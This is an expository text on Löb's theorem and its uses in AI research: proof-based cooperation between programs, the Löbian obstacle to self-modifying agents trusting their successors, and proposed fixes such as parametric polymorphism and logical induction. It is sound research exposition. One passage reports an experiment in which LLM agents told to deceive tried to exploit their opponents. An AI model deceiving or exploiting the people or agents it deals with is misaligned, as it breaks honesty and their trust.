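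Löb's theorem fails for the bounded box with a single fixed limit. A finite check of every string of up to 1,000 characters lets PA prove that none of them is a proof of 2 + 2 = 5. So PA proves □_1000(2 + 2 = 5) → 2 + 2 = 5, although it does not prove 2 + 2 = 5. PA cannot prove that, *for every k*, 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof of at most k characters, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. A bounded version of Löb's theorem therefore has to cover all limits at once.

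### What each step costs

Andrew Critch proved such a theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. The paper measures proof length in characters, because a three-line proof is no use if one line is too long to store. It writes numbers in binary, because in PA's usual notation the number k alone takes more than k characters, and it also lets proofs define abbreviations.

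Each step of Löb's proof that handles boxes now has a price:

- *Distribution.* A proof of A → B with a characters and a proof of A with b characters combine into a proof of B with at most a + b + c characters, where c is a constant.
- *The third derivability condition.* If A has a proof of at most k characters, then □_k A has a proof of at most E(k) characters. The function E measures how much longer a proof becomes when PA has to describe and check it.
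- *Particular cases.* If PA proves a statement about all numbers in N characters, the case for the number k takes about 2N + log k characters, where log k is roughly the number of binary digits in k.

Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in a well-designed proof system, because a proof that records which earlier lines each step uses is quick to check.

### The bounded theorem

Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function that eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of E(c · log k), for every constant c. Suppose PA proves

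for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

Then there is a number K such that PA proves p(k) for every k > K.

The proof follows Löb's. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that f outgrows E(g(k)). Below, f and g stand for f(k) and g(k).

1. A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a variable gives a formula B(k) such that PA proves, for every k, B(k) ↔ (□_g B(k) → p(k)).
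2. Suppose □_g B(k). Then □_g B(k) → p(k) has a proof only slightly longer than g, and □_g B(k) has a proof of at most E(g) characters. Together they give a proof of p(k), which for large k has fewer than f characters.
3. By hypothesis, p(k) follows. So PA proves □_g B(k) → p(k) for all large k, and this is equivalent to B(k).
4. Steps 1 to 3 form a single proof of some fixed length N. So B(k) has a proof of about 2N + log k characters, which is less than g for large k. PA can verify this, so it proves □_g B(k) and, by step 3, p(k).

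For FairBot, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and let f(k) = k. PA proves the hypothesis from the program's code. If E(k) is proportional to k, the growth condition holds too, so two copies of FairBot_k cooperate for every large enough k.

When two agents have different limits, one may be unable to prove anything about the other. A proof about FairBot_n must mention n, which may have more digits than FairBot_m's limit allows. Critch therefore considers agents that search further when the opponent's program is longer, up to k + G(ℓ) characters for a program of ℓ characters. If G grows fast enough, any two such agents cooperate when both their limits are above some threshold, even if the limits differ. If E(k) is proportional to k, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough.

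### How large must k be?

Critch's proof shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value. Step 4 requires g to exceed 2N, and step 2 requires f to exceed g + E(g). If E(g) is at least g, the argument for FairBot works only when k is more than about 4N, where N is the length of a complete formal proof about proofs. Another argument might work for a smaller k. If k is too small for either program to complete any proof, both defect.

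Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to check theorems about programs with limited search, including one showing that FairBot cooperates with itself when k is large. Some of their other results still depend on open questions about proof length. Oesterheld notes that PrudentBot is more sensitive than FairBot to which proofs it searches, and that this also leaves open problems.

Even when a short enough proof exists, a program still has to find it. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives 50¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, which is too many to try.

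### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a lemma that can replace Löb's theorem in some arguments for cooperation: if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then so is x. Its proof takes six lines.

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by hypothesis.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

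Löb's proof constructs a self-referential sentence B and uses □B → □□B. This proof does neither, so it works in K and in every logic that extends K with the same rules.

We can also prove this using frames. Suppose the hypothesis holds at every world, but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so u sees a world v where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that v sees a world where x is false. This makes □x false at v, which is a contradiction. The argument does not assume that the frame is transitive.

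The lemma needs less logic than Löb's theorem because its hypothesis, □(□x → x) → x, is stronger than Löb's, □x → x. If x is false at a world that sees only itself, Löb's hypothesis is true there but the lemma's is false. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (Demski, 2025) points out that □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x in GL, so the two hypotheses are equivalent there.

The weaker requirements matter if □x means "x has a probability above 90%". Distribution then fails, because A → B and A can each have probability 95% while B has only 90%. Payor's proof needs only that theorems have probability 1 and that B is at least as probable as A if A implies B. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* explores this use of the lemma because Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic belief.

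### Cooperation by Payor's lemma

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, applies Payor's lemma to groups. Suppose there are three agents, each with a proof system that extends PA. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □X mean that all three systems prove X. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E, that is, "if we can all prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does". Together, the three rules give □(□E → E) → E, and the lemma gives E. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this argument, compared with 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

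With two agents, only one needs a new rule. In Payor (2023), *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, A cooperates if it proves "if my cooperation is provable, B cooperates", while B is an ordinary FairBot. The implication follows directly from B's code, so A proves it and cooperates. B can prove that A cooperates by the same short argument, so B cooperates too.

The agents' design must now supply what Löb's theorem provided. The agents must check a conditional about provable cooperation, and the programmer must specify in advance who belongs to the group and what counts as cooperating. Demski describes Critch's rule as a fixed strategy for a known game and has not yet found a general decision procedure based on it. Payor also concedes that the mechanism resembles Löb's theorem. A sentence X equivalent to □(X → A) gives a proof of Löb's theorem for A, but this proof needs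 both self-reference and □X → □□X.

With unlimited search, the new rule gives FairBot again, as *Is there only one FairBot?* observes. If p is "I cooperate" and q is "my opponent cooperates", the rule is p ↔ □(□p → q). Its solution in GL is p ↔ □q, which is FairBot's rule.

With limited search, an agent that follows the rule can be exploited. Suppose an agent looks for a proof of at most m characters that "if my cooperation has a proof of at most k characters, my opponent cooperates", and cooperates if it finds one. Against DefectBot, no proof of at most k characters shows that the agent cooperates. If m is much larger than k, the agent can prove this by checking every string of at most k characters. This also proves the conditional, because its first half is false, so the agent cooperates while DefectBot defects.

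A comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* suggests reversing the two limits. The agent cooperates if it finds a proof of i characters that "if my cooperation has a proof of at most i + C characters, my opponent cooperates". If C more characters are enough to extend this proof into a proof that the agent cooperates, the condition is met and the opponent cooperates too. The comment does not prove that a constant C is enough.

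### Running the opponent instead

Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, introduced in the last section, cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent instead of searching for proofs. When two such programs meet, each run ends the chain of simulations with probability ε. The chain has 1/ε runs on average, or ten if ε is 0.1.

A smaller ε makes the chains longer, but a larger one makes the program easier to exploit. DefectBot gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. If ε is at most 2/3, this is no more than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

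Oesterheld proved that any two of these four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium:

- FairBot;
- the program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates";
- ε-grounded FairBot, with ε above 0 and at most 2/3;
- a PrudentBot that requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is at most 1 − ε.

Analyzing the match between ε-grounded FairBot and the second program does not require Löb's theorem, because ε-grounded FairBot copies its opponent's move, so PA can prove directly that it cooperates if its opponent does.

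Oesterheld's proofs assume unlimited search. But the argument for FairBot and the simulator also satisfies the hypothesis of Critch's theorem, so FairBot_k and the simulator cooperate for large enough k. The match still takes a lot of computation, since the simulator usually has to run FairBot_k's entire search.

### Experiments with language models

Language models can write programs for these games and predict what other programs will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested prediction by asking models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They also tested versions with the class names hidden and versions with every name scrambled, to stop models from relying on familiar names.

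| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names lowered the best scores by only a few points, which suggests that those models were following the logic of the code. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict. Much stronger models have appeared since.

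In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs. Two agents each submitted 10 Python programs, one at a time, and saw the other's code and the results before writing the next. Each pair of programs played 10 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not substantially outscore them.

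In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini write a program in response to its opponent's code, then revise it using error messages and game results. They used three games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In one, the best pair of actions gives each player 11, but a mismatch can give each of them -30. The programs quickly settled on the best pair in all three games. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, the average result stayed unstable. Players have no incentive to defect in any of these games, so the experiments do not test the problem that FairBot solves.

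No model in these experiments cooperates through Löb's theorem. In the prediction test, the opponent always cooperates and never reads any code, so the two players don't have to predict each other. Lin and colleagues hold one program fixed while the model writes the other, and they replace formal proof with the model's own reading of the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's programs can analyse each other's code, but they also play repeatedly, so ordinary reciprocity can sustain cooperation. Such agents can reach mutual cooperation, as FairBot does, but they lack its guarantee against exploitation, which depends on sound proofs.

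## Why an agent cannot prove that its equal is reliable

A program that acts only on what it can prove may have to decide whether to build another program of the same kind. It then needs a proof about the other program's proofs, and Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. It also affects a program that rewrites its own code, because the rewritten program is in effect a successor.

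In his announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explains why such a program might require proof. If each of 100 rewrites had an independent 1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 63%. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk at each step. Yudkowsky concedes that a realistic AI would work very differently, but argues that anyone who cannot solve the simple version is far from building a stable self-modifying AI. A commenter replied that work on any one model of AI is unlikely to be relevant because so many models are possible.

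### The argument, premise by premise

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing. A separate component, which the agent need not trust, suggests other actions and supplies proofs in their favour. The agent's theory T is a sound extension of PA, and □ means provability in T. An action is *safe* if it serves the agent's goal at least as well as the default.

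1. *Acting on proofs.* The agent departs from the default only if T proves that the other action is safe. Building a successor is one such action.
2. *An equal successor.* The successor follows the same rule and uses the same theory. From its code, T proves that if the successor takes an action b other than the default, then □(b is safe).
3. *Unforeseeable choices.* The agent does not know which action the successor will take, so its argument must cover every b.
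4. *Reflection.* For every b, T proves □(b is safe) → b is safe.

If all four premises held, T would prove that whatever the successor does is safe, and the agent could build it. (We assume that the successor's default is no worse than the agent's own.)

The third premise rests on the Vingean principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* explains that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent can therefore reason about a smarter successor's actions only in general terms.

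### Where the argument fails

The fourth premise is false. By Löb's theorem, T proves □(b is safe) → (b is safe) only for those actions b that it already proves safe. Even if T proves that b is harmful, it can't prove that the successor won't find a proof that b is safe.

The general claim has the same problem. Let A be "every action is safe", and suppose T proves the reflection principle for all b at once.

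1. T proves that □A implies □(b is safe) for every b.
2. By reflection, it follows that every b is safe, which is A.
3. So T proves □A → A and, by Löb's theorem, A.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that nothing the successor could do would then be worse than the default.

The first agent's builders can justify it by saying that T is sound, so any action the agent proves safe really is safe. The agent cannot repeat this argument in T to justify an equal successor.

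PA can prove reflection for proofs of at most k characters, so a parent could verify a successor limited to such proofs. But the obvious proof checks every string up to that length, which requires the parent to carry out the successor's whole search in advance.

### Successors with weaker theories

A theory can prove reflection for a weaker one. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of theories in which T₀ is ZFC and Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus every reflection principle for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can justify a successor that uses T₆, which can justify one that uses T₅, and so on. The seventh successor uses T₀ and cannot justify another in this way.

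The theories PA+n add only consistency statements, which are enough for some goals. Suppose PA+2 proves a false sentence of the form "for every x, B(x)", where B is mechanically checkable. Then some number is a counterexample, which PA+2 can verify by calculation, so PA+2 is inconsistent. Since PA+3 proves that PA+2 is consistent, it also proves that PA+2 is right about all sentences of this form. Fallenstein gives the goal "do not destroy the world" as an example in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. This goal has the required form if a bounded computation can settle whether the world still exists at time t.

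A theory can prove that PA is consistent without proving reflection for every sentence. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, but we saw earlier that it does not prove □□⊥ → □⊥, where □ means provability in PA. This formula is the instance of reflection for □⊥, which states that if PA proves □⊥, then □⊥ is true.

If the goal has the simpler form, an agent that uses PA+3 can build one that uses PA+2, which can build one that uses PA+1, which can build one that uses PA.

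| Agent's theory | Heights at which its added axiom is true | Strongest PA+m it proves consistent |
|---|---|---|
| PA+3 | 3 and up | PA+2 |
| PA+2 | 2 and up | PA+1 |
| PA+1 | 1 and up | PA |
| PA | all (no added axiom) | none |

The last column follows from the heights. The consistency of PA+m is true at exactly the worlds of height m + 1 or more, so PA+n proves it exactly when m is less than n. In a finite frame, every step to an accessible world lowers the height, so a path from a world of height 3 has at most three steps. Likewise, the line that starts with PA+3 can have at most three successors.

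Each generation can prove less than its parent. For example, FairBot with PA+1 cooperates with WaitFairBot₀, but if it replaces itself with a version that uses PA, both programs defect. An agent that uses PA can still build a successor that uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, since PA proves any finite set of its own axioms consistent, but that successor loses some of PA's induction axioms.

Starting with a stronger theory allows a longer sequence of successors, but the sequence is still finite. The theory PA+ω, which contains the axioms of every PA+n, proves each PA+n consistent. But an agent that uses PA+ω must choose a particular n for its successor, and only finitely many successors can follow. The same is true for larger ordinals, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

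### Can the descent go on forever?

Consistent theories cannot form a circle in which each proves the next consistent. Suppose T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, and T₁ proves that T₂ is. If T₂ were inconsistent, T₁ would also prove that, by calculation, and would itself be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in T₀, so T₀ proves that T₂ is consistent. Repeating the step around the circle shows that T₀ proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. So two agents with different consistent theories cannot each prove the other's theory consistent.

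Haim Gaifman asked whether an infinite sequence of this kind could be computable. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, record the answer, which Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay found:

- There is a computable sequence of sound theories extending PA in which each theory proves that the next is consistent.
- There is no computable sequence of consistent theories extending PA for which *PA proves* that each theory proves the next one consistent.

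Computable descending sequences therefore exist, but PA cannot prove of any of them that the whole sequence descends.

Löb's theorem gives a short proof of the second part. Suppose PA proves that, for every n, Tₙ contains PA and Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Let X be the statement "every Tₙ is inconsistent", and let □ mean provability in PA.

1. If □X, then every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, because Tₙ contains PA.
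2. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so every Tₙ is inconsistent.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2, so it proves □X → X and, by Löb's theorem, X.

Since PA is sound, every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

For the first part, Fallenstein gives an explicit example, found with Paul Christiano. Let Tₙ be PA plus the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent." If ZFC is consistent, PA proves for each particular n that n codes no such proof, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA does not prove the single statement that no n codes such a proof, because it does not prove that ZFC is consistent.

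These theories are themselves consistent. Suppose first that ZFC were inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. Then Tₙ would be equivalent to PA, Tₙ₋₁ to PA+1, and so on down to T₀, which would be equivalent to PA+n. ZFC can prove this, and it can prove that every PA+n is consistent. So ZFC proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent. Now suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC would prove that T₀ is inconsistent and would therefore prove its own consistency, which a consistent ZFC cannot do. So T₀ is consistent. The later theories are too, since if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it is inconsistent.

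Each theory in this sequence is still weaker than the one before, but the loss becomes slight, as Fallenstein shows that from some point on all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength. The sequence is also highly artificial. Pakhomov and Walsh note in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) that the theories mathematicians use in practice seem to be well-ordered by consistency strength. Nobody has a definition of "natural theory" that would turn this observation into a theorem.

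If agents require their successors to be more than consistent, even artificial sequences can end. A theory is *1-consistent* if it is consistent with every true sentence of the form "for every x, B(x)", and *2-consistent* if it is consistent with every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that B(x, y)". In both definitions, B is mechanically checkable.

| Each theory proves that the next is | It can then trust the next about claims such as | Is there an infinite computable sequence? |
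|---|---|---|
| consistent | the world is never destroyed | yes |
| 1-consistent | every request eventually gets an answer | yes |
| 2-consistent | the error rate tends to zero | no, if the theories are 2-consistent |

Pakhomov and Walsh derive the last row from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let D be the statement that there is a computable sequence of theories extending PA whose first member is 2-consistent and in which each theory proves the next 2-consistent. They show that D, added to a basic theory of arithmetic, would let that theory prove its own consistency. With PA as the basic theory, the argument runs as follows:

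1. Given D, let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be such a sequence. Let E be the statement that T₁, T₂, … extend PA and that each proves the next 2-consistent.
2. E is true and has the form "for every x there is a y", where y codes the required proofs. Since T₀ is 2-consistent, T₀ + E is consistent.
3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. So T₀ + E proves D, with T₁ as the first member.
4. Therefore PA + D is consistent.

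This reasoning takes place inside PA + D, so PA + D proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Hence D is false. Step 2 needs 2-consistency because a theory with a weaker property might refute E.

So for a goal such as never destroying the world, a line of successors can continue forever, although PA cannot prove this about the line as a whole. But no computable line can continue forever if each agent must trust the next about every claim as complex as the one about error rates. Łełyk and Walsh show that whether a noncomputable line can continue forever under the same requirement depends on how one describes the line in arithmetic.

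### An agent and its own later conclusions

The obstacle arises even with a single agent. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine now knows that A is provable (□A), but it does not know A. It must still fetch the proof and check every line, although it knows that the check will succeed.

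The machine may also have a short proof that a proof of A exists when the proof of A itself is too long to write out.

Letting the machine act on □A as well as on A would solve both problems, but Weaver gives two others that it would not solve. One is that the machine may prove "A or □A" without proving either A or □A. This happens when A is ¬□⊥. If ¬□⊥ is false, the theory proves everything, including ¬□⊥, so "A or □A" is a theorem. But a consistent theory does not prove ¬□⊥, and a sound one does not prove □¬□⊥.

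The other problem is that a theory can prove every case of a general statement without proving the statement itself. We saw that PA proves "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA" for each number n, but not for all n at once. The same is true of the machine's theory and its own proofs, so the machine cannot draw the general conclusion even though it can prove that every case is provable. Either n codes no proof of a contradiction, and a calculation confirms this, or it does, and the theory proves everything.

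### Unsafe, unprovable or refused

*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a game that separates three easily confused claims: that a successor is unsafe, that T cannot prove it safe, and that the agent will refuse to build it. Agents A₁, A₂, … move in turn, and each can quit for 0, explode for −10, or continue. If Aₙ continues, it gets 1/2ⁿ plus whatever the next agent gets. Each agent goes down a list of utilities and takes the first action that PA proves will yield at least the utility being checked.

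Suppose every agent first searches for a PA proof that exploding yields at least 1. PA refutes that claim, so the search succeeds only if PA is inconsistent. So no agent will explode, but PA cannot prove that A₂ won't, because PA would then prove its own consistency. PA can prove that quitting yields 0, but not that continuing yields anything above −9. A₁ therefore quits, although continuing would have yielded at least 1/2.

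- *Is A₂ unsafe?* No. PA does not prove that it is unsafe, either.
- *Is its safety unprovable?* In PA, yes. PA+1 proves that A₂ will not explode.
- *Does A₁ refuse to continue?* Yes, because its rule counts only what PA proves.

Whether an agent can prove that its successor is reliable depends on how the successor works, even if both use the same theory. Suppose instead that each agent Aₙ first tests whether continuing yields at least some amount below 2/2ⁿ, the total reward if everyone continues. If PA proves that all agents continue, it proves each of these bounds, so every first test succeeds and all agents continue. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they all continue. This result fails if the agents test exploding first.

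Whether an agent refuses to rely on its equal's proofs depends on its rule for acting. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent which acts on its own proofs must already believe that its logic is sound, even though it cannot prove this, and that it can extend the same belief to other agents' proofs. Löb's theorem rules out proving this belief in T, but not holding it.

It can also be hard for an agent to justify staying unchanged. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than staying unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares observe that the machine cannot prove its own theory consistent, so it cannot show that a new version with the same theory would be reliable. It also cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. If its theory were inconsistent, its present version might accept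 a faulty proof that happened to recommend the best possible policy, and the machine cannot rule this out.

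## Proposed ways for an agent to trust its successors

An agent that acts only on proofs cannot justify building a successor that relies on the same theory, because the theory cannot prove that everything it proves safe is in fact safe. Some proposals change the theory so that a weaker form of reflection is enough. Others replace proof with probability, or have someone check every change so that the agent never needs general trust in its successor.

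### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on the Löbian obstacle described two ways for agents to keep relying on proofs. One, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent in the line the same theory but makes each agent's trust in its successor depend on an unknown number.

Add a constant κ to the language of PA. Let T contain PA's axioms and, for every formula φ(κ), the axiom

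κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ means provability in T itself. If φ does not mention κ, this is the ordinary reflection principle under the condition that κ is positive. T cannot prove that condition. If it did, it would prove reflection for every arithmetical sentence and so, by Löb's theorem, every arithmetical sentence.

T is consistent, and κ can have any value:

- If κ = 0, the new axioms are trivially true.
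- Suppose the axioms are true when κ = n, and now let κ = n + 1. If T proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, because a proof from true axioms has a true conclusion. Since n is κ − 1, the new axiom holds.

Suppose that an agent at step t acts only if T proves that the world survives through step t + κ. Its successor follows the same rule at step t + 1, so it needs a proof that the world survives through step t + 1 + κ. The agent can now reason by cases:

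- If κ > 0, the successor's proof implies the same statement with κ reduced by 1, so the world survives through step t + κ.
- If κ = 0, the world only has to survive step t, which does not depend on the successor.

The agent therefore has the proof it needs to build a successor with exactly its own theory. Since T's axioms are true for every value of κ, the proof also shows that the world survives through step t + n for every n, which means it survives forever.

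The method still loses strength at each step, but the loss is now in the assumption about κ. T with the axiom κ > n + 1 proves the consistency of T with the axiom κ > n, just as PA+(n+1) proves the consistency of PA+n. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* extends the method to infinite ordinals. One worry raised in the discussion of that paper is that the line of successors is in effect finite, because some agent will discover that κ is too small. The reply is that no agent ever discovers anything about κ, so each can always build the next. It remains unclear what κ would mean to an agent that has to act in the world, and the agent must restate its goals in terms of this unknown horizon.

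### A sequence of theories with a false belief

The other construction, due to Herreshoff, uses an infinite sequence of theories. Tₙ consists of PA and, for every φ, the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". PA can check this condition for any particular n, so Tₙ proves every reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁. This is more than in Fallenstein's sequence, described in the last section, where each theory proves the next one consistent. Herreshoff's theories are consistent by a similar argument to the one for Fallenstein's sequence.

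But every Tₙ also proves C, the statement that ZFC is inconsistent. Let X be "every Tₙ proves C", and let □ mean provability in PA.

1. If □X, then every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves C.
2. Tₙ can then prove C by cases. If n codes a contradiction in ZFC, C is immediate. If not, C follows from Tₙ's reflection axiom.
3. So □X implies X. PA can verify this, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

Since PA is sound, X is true. An agent that uses T₀ therefore believes that the chain of trust breaks at some number, although no such number exists if ZFC is consistent. Others can exploit this false belief, just as they can exploit a FairBot that uses PA + □⊥.

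### The procrastination paradox

Herreshoff's agents have a worse problem, which Yudkowsky described in 2013. At each step n = 0, 1, 2, …, agent n, which uses Tₙ, can press a button. The agents' only goal is for at least one of them to press it eventually. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

1. Agent n + 1 either presses the button or finds a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent presses it.
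2. Since Tₙ proves reflection for Tₙ₊₁, a later agent does press it in the second case.
3. In both cases, some agent after n presses the button. Tₙ proves this, so agent n does not press.

This holds for every n, so no agent ever presses the button. Every agent has proved a false statement, but no observation at any finite step contradicts it.

The paradox arises only if the future is infinite. If there is a last step, the last agent has no successor to leave the task to, so it presses the button, and all the earlier agents are correct to rely on it.

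Fallenstein and Soares present the paradox and the Löbian obstacle as opposite dangers. In the paradox the agent trusts its successors too readily, while the Löbian obstacle leaves it unable to justify building them. Parametric polymorphism avoids both. Suppose the agent at step t presses the button unless T proves that a later agent will press it by step t + κ. Everything T proves is true when κ = 0, so if T proved this, a later agent would press the button by step t, which is impossible. T therefore doesn't prove it, and the first agent presses the button.

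Fallenstein's sequence also avoids the paradox, because its theories are sound. If one of them proves that a later agent presses, then a later agent does. But each theory proves only the consistency of the next, so an agent cannot rely on its successor's proofs that something will *eventually* happen.

The forum post *Vingean Reflection* therefore counts both problems as solved, and notes that researchers have not explained clearly enough why they are still dissatisfied with the solutions. One concern it lists is an agent's trust in its own later conclusions.

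### Replacing provability with another notion

Weaver addresses that concern by adding an assertibility predicate to PA. The machine may act once a sentence is assertible, and it can verify that whatever its theory proves is assertible. If an assistant reports a proof of A, the machine can therefore act without checking the proof again.

The solution does not extend to an assistant that acts on its own. We saw that no predicate satisfying the first derivability condition lets a consistent theory prove reflection for every sentence, and this applies to both assertibility and Rosser's predicate. So the machine still cannot affirm that its own reasoning is sound, which it would have to do before giving the assistant general permission to act. Weaver suggests letting the assistant think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change.

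*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead drops one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem. It describes agents whose knowledge is true and whose beliefs are consistent, but who do not always know whether they know something. This is a reasonable description of people. The approach does not help an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a theory like PA, because provability in such a theory satisfies all three derivability conditions whatever logic we use to describe the agent.

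### Probabilities that describe themselves

An agent could also stop demanding proof and act on probabilities. It then needs a probability distribution P over sentences, including sentences about P. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proposed a reflection principle for such distributions in 2013. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a < b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

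P is correct about its own values to any finite precision, but not exactly. This inexactness matters for self-referential sentences, such as a sentence D equivalent to "P(D) < 1/2".

- If P(D) were less than 1/2, P would be certain of this and therefore certain of D, so P(D) would be 1.
- If P(D) were greater than 1/2, P would be certain of this too, so P(D) would be 0.
- So P(D) is exactly 1/2. P is certain that P(D) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and the same for any narrower interval around 1/2, but it remains uncertain on which side of 1/2 the value lies.

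The four researchers proved that a coherent distribution with this property exists. The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presented the result as a fundamentally new approach to the Löbian obstacle. But the proof does not show how to compute the distribution, and the principle does not prevent procrastination. Agents that trust one another in this way can all be certain that somebody will press the button later, even though none of them ever does.

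### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical inductors, which are computable processes that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them every day. We can think of a sentence's probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

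One consequence is a form of self-trust. Let Pₙ be the probabilities on day n, let f(n) be a later day, and take any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ and thresholds pₙ. Then, with an error that tends to 0 as n grows,

Pₙ(φₙ and P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ≥ pₙ × Pₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ).

The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "> pₙ" with a continuous approximation. For example, suppose the inductor learns only that its later self will assign a sentence a probability above 90%. It should then assign the sentence at least about 90% now, unless it considered this news vanishingly unlikely. If prices kept violating the inequality, a trader could profit by betting on the difference between today's prices and later ones.

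The inductor trusts a reasoner that has thought for longer, which the Löbian obstacle seemed to rule out. But this trust holds only in the limit, with no guarantee for any particular day, and it concerns beliefs, not actions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. That is a serious problem for updateless decision theory, which judges every action by the agent's initial beliefs.

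### When an agent has no reason to change itself

Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. They study agents that use one of two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT 1.1 agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy gives a response to every possible observation. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses each response separately.

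For UDT 1.1, they need to assume only that a policy's expected utility is determined by its outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some policy that does not, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole policy at once and has no later decision to trust.

UDT 1.0 leaves decisions for later, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. When it makes the second choice, it knows it is the second. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself.

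Their main theorem rules out such cases by assumption and concludes that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Each self-modification may change only one response, and it may not force a further self-modification. Let m be an action at observation o that also forces the response b to another observation o′. Let m* look the same from outside but change nothing, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. The argument has five steps, each with its assumption in brackets:

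1. The action m is exactly as good as m* combined with the response b at o′ (*Fine-Grained Fairness*).
2. This is no better than the best pair of responses to o and o′ in which the response to o modifies nothing (by the definition of "best").
3. That pair is no better than the best such response to o, given that the agent will respond to o′ with "whatever belongs to the best pair" (*Faith in Joint Argmax*).
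4. The agent is certain that this response to o′ is also the one UDT 1.0 picks when it considers o′ alone (*Action Coordination*).
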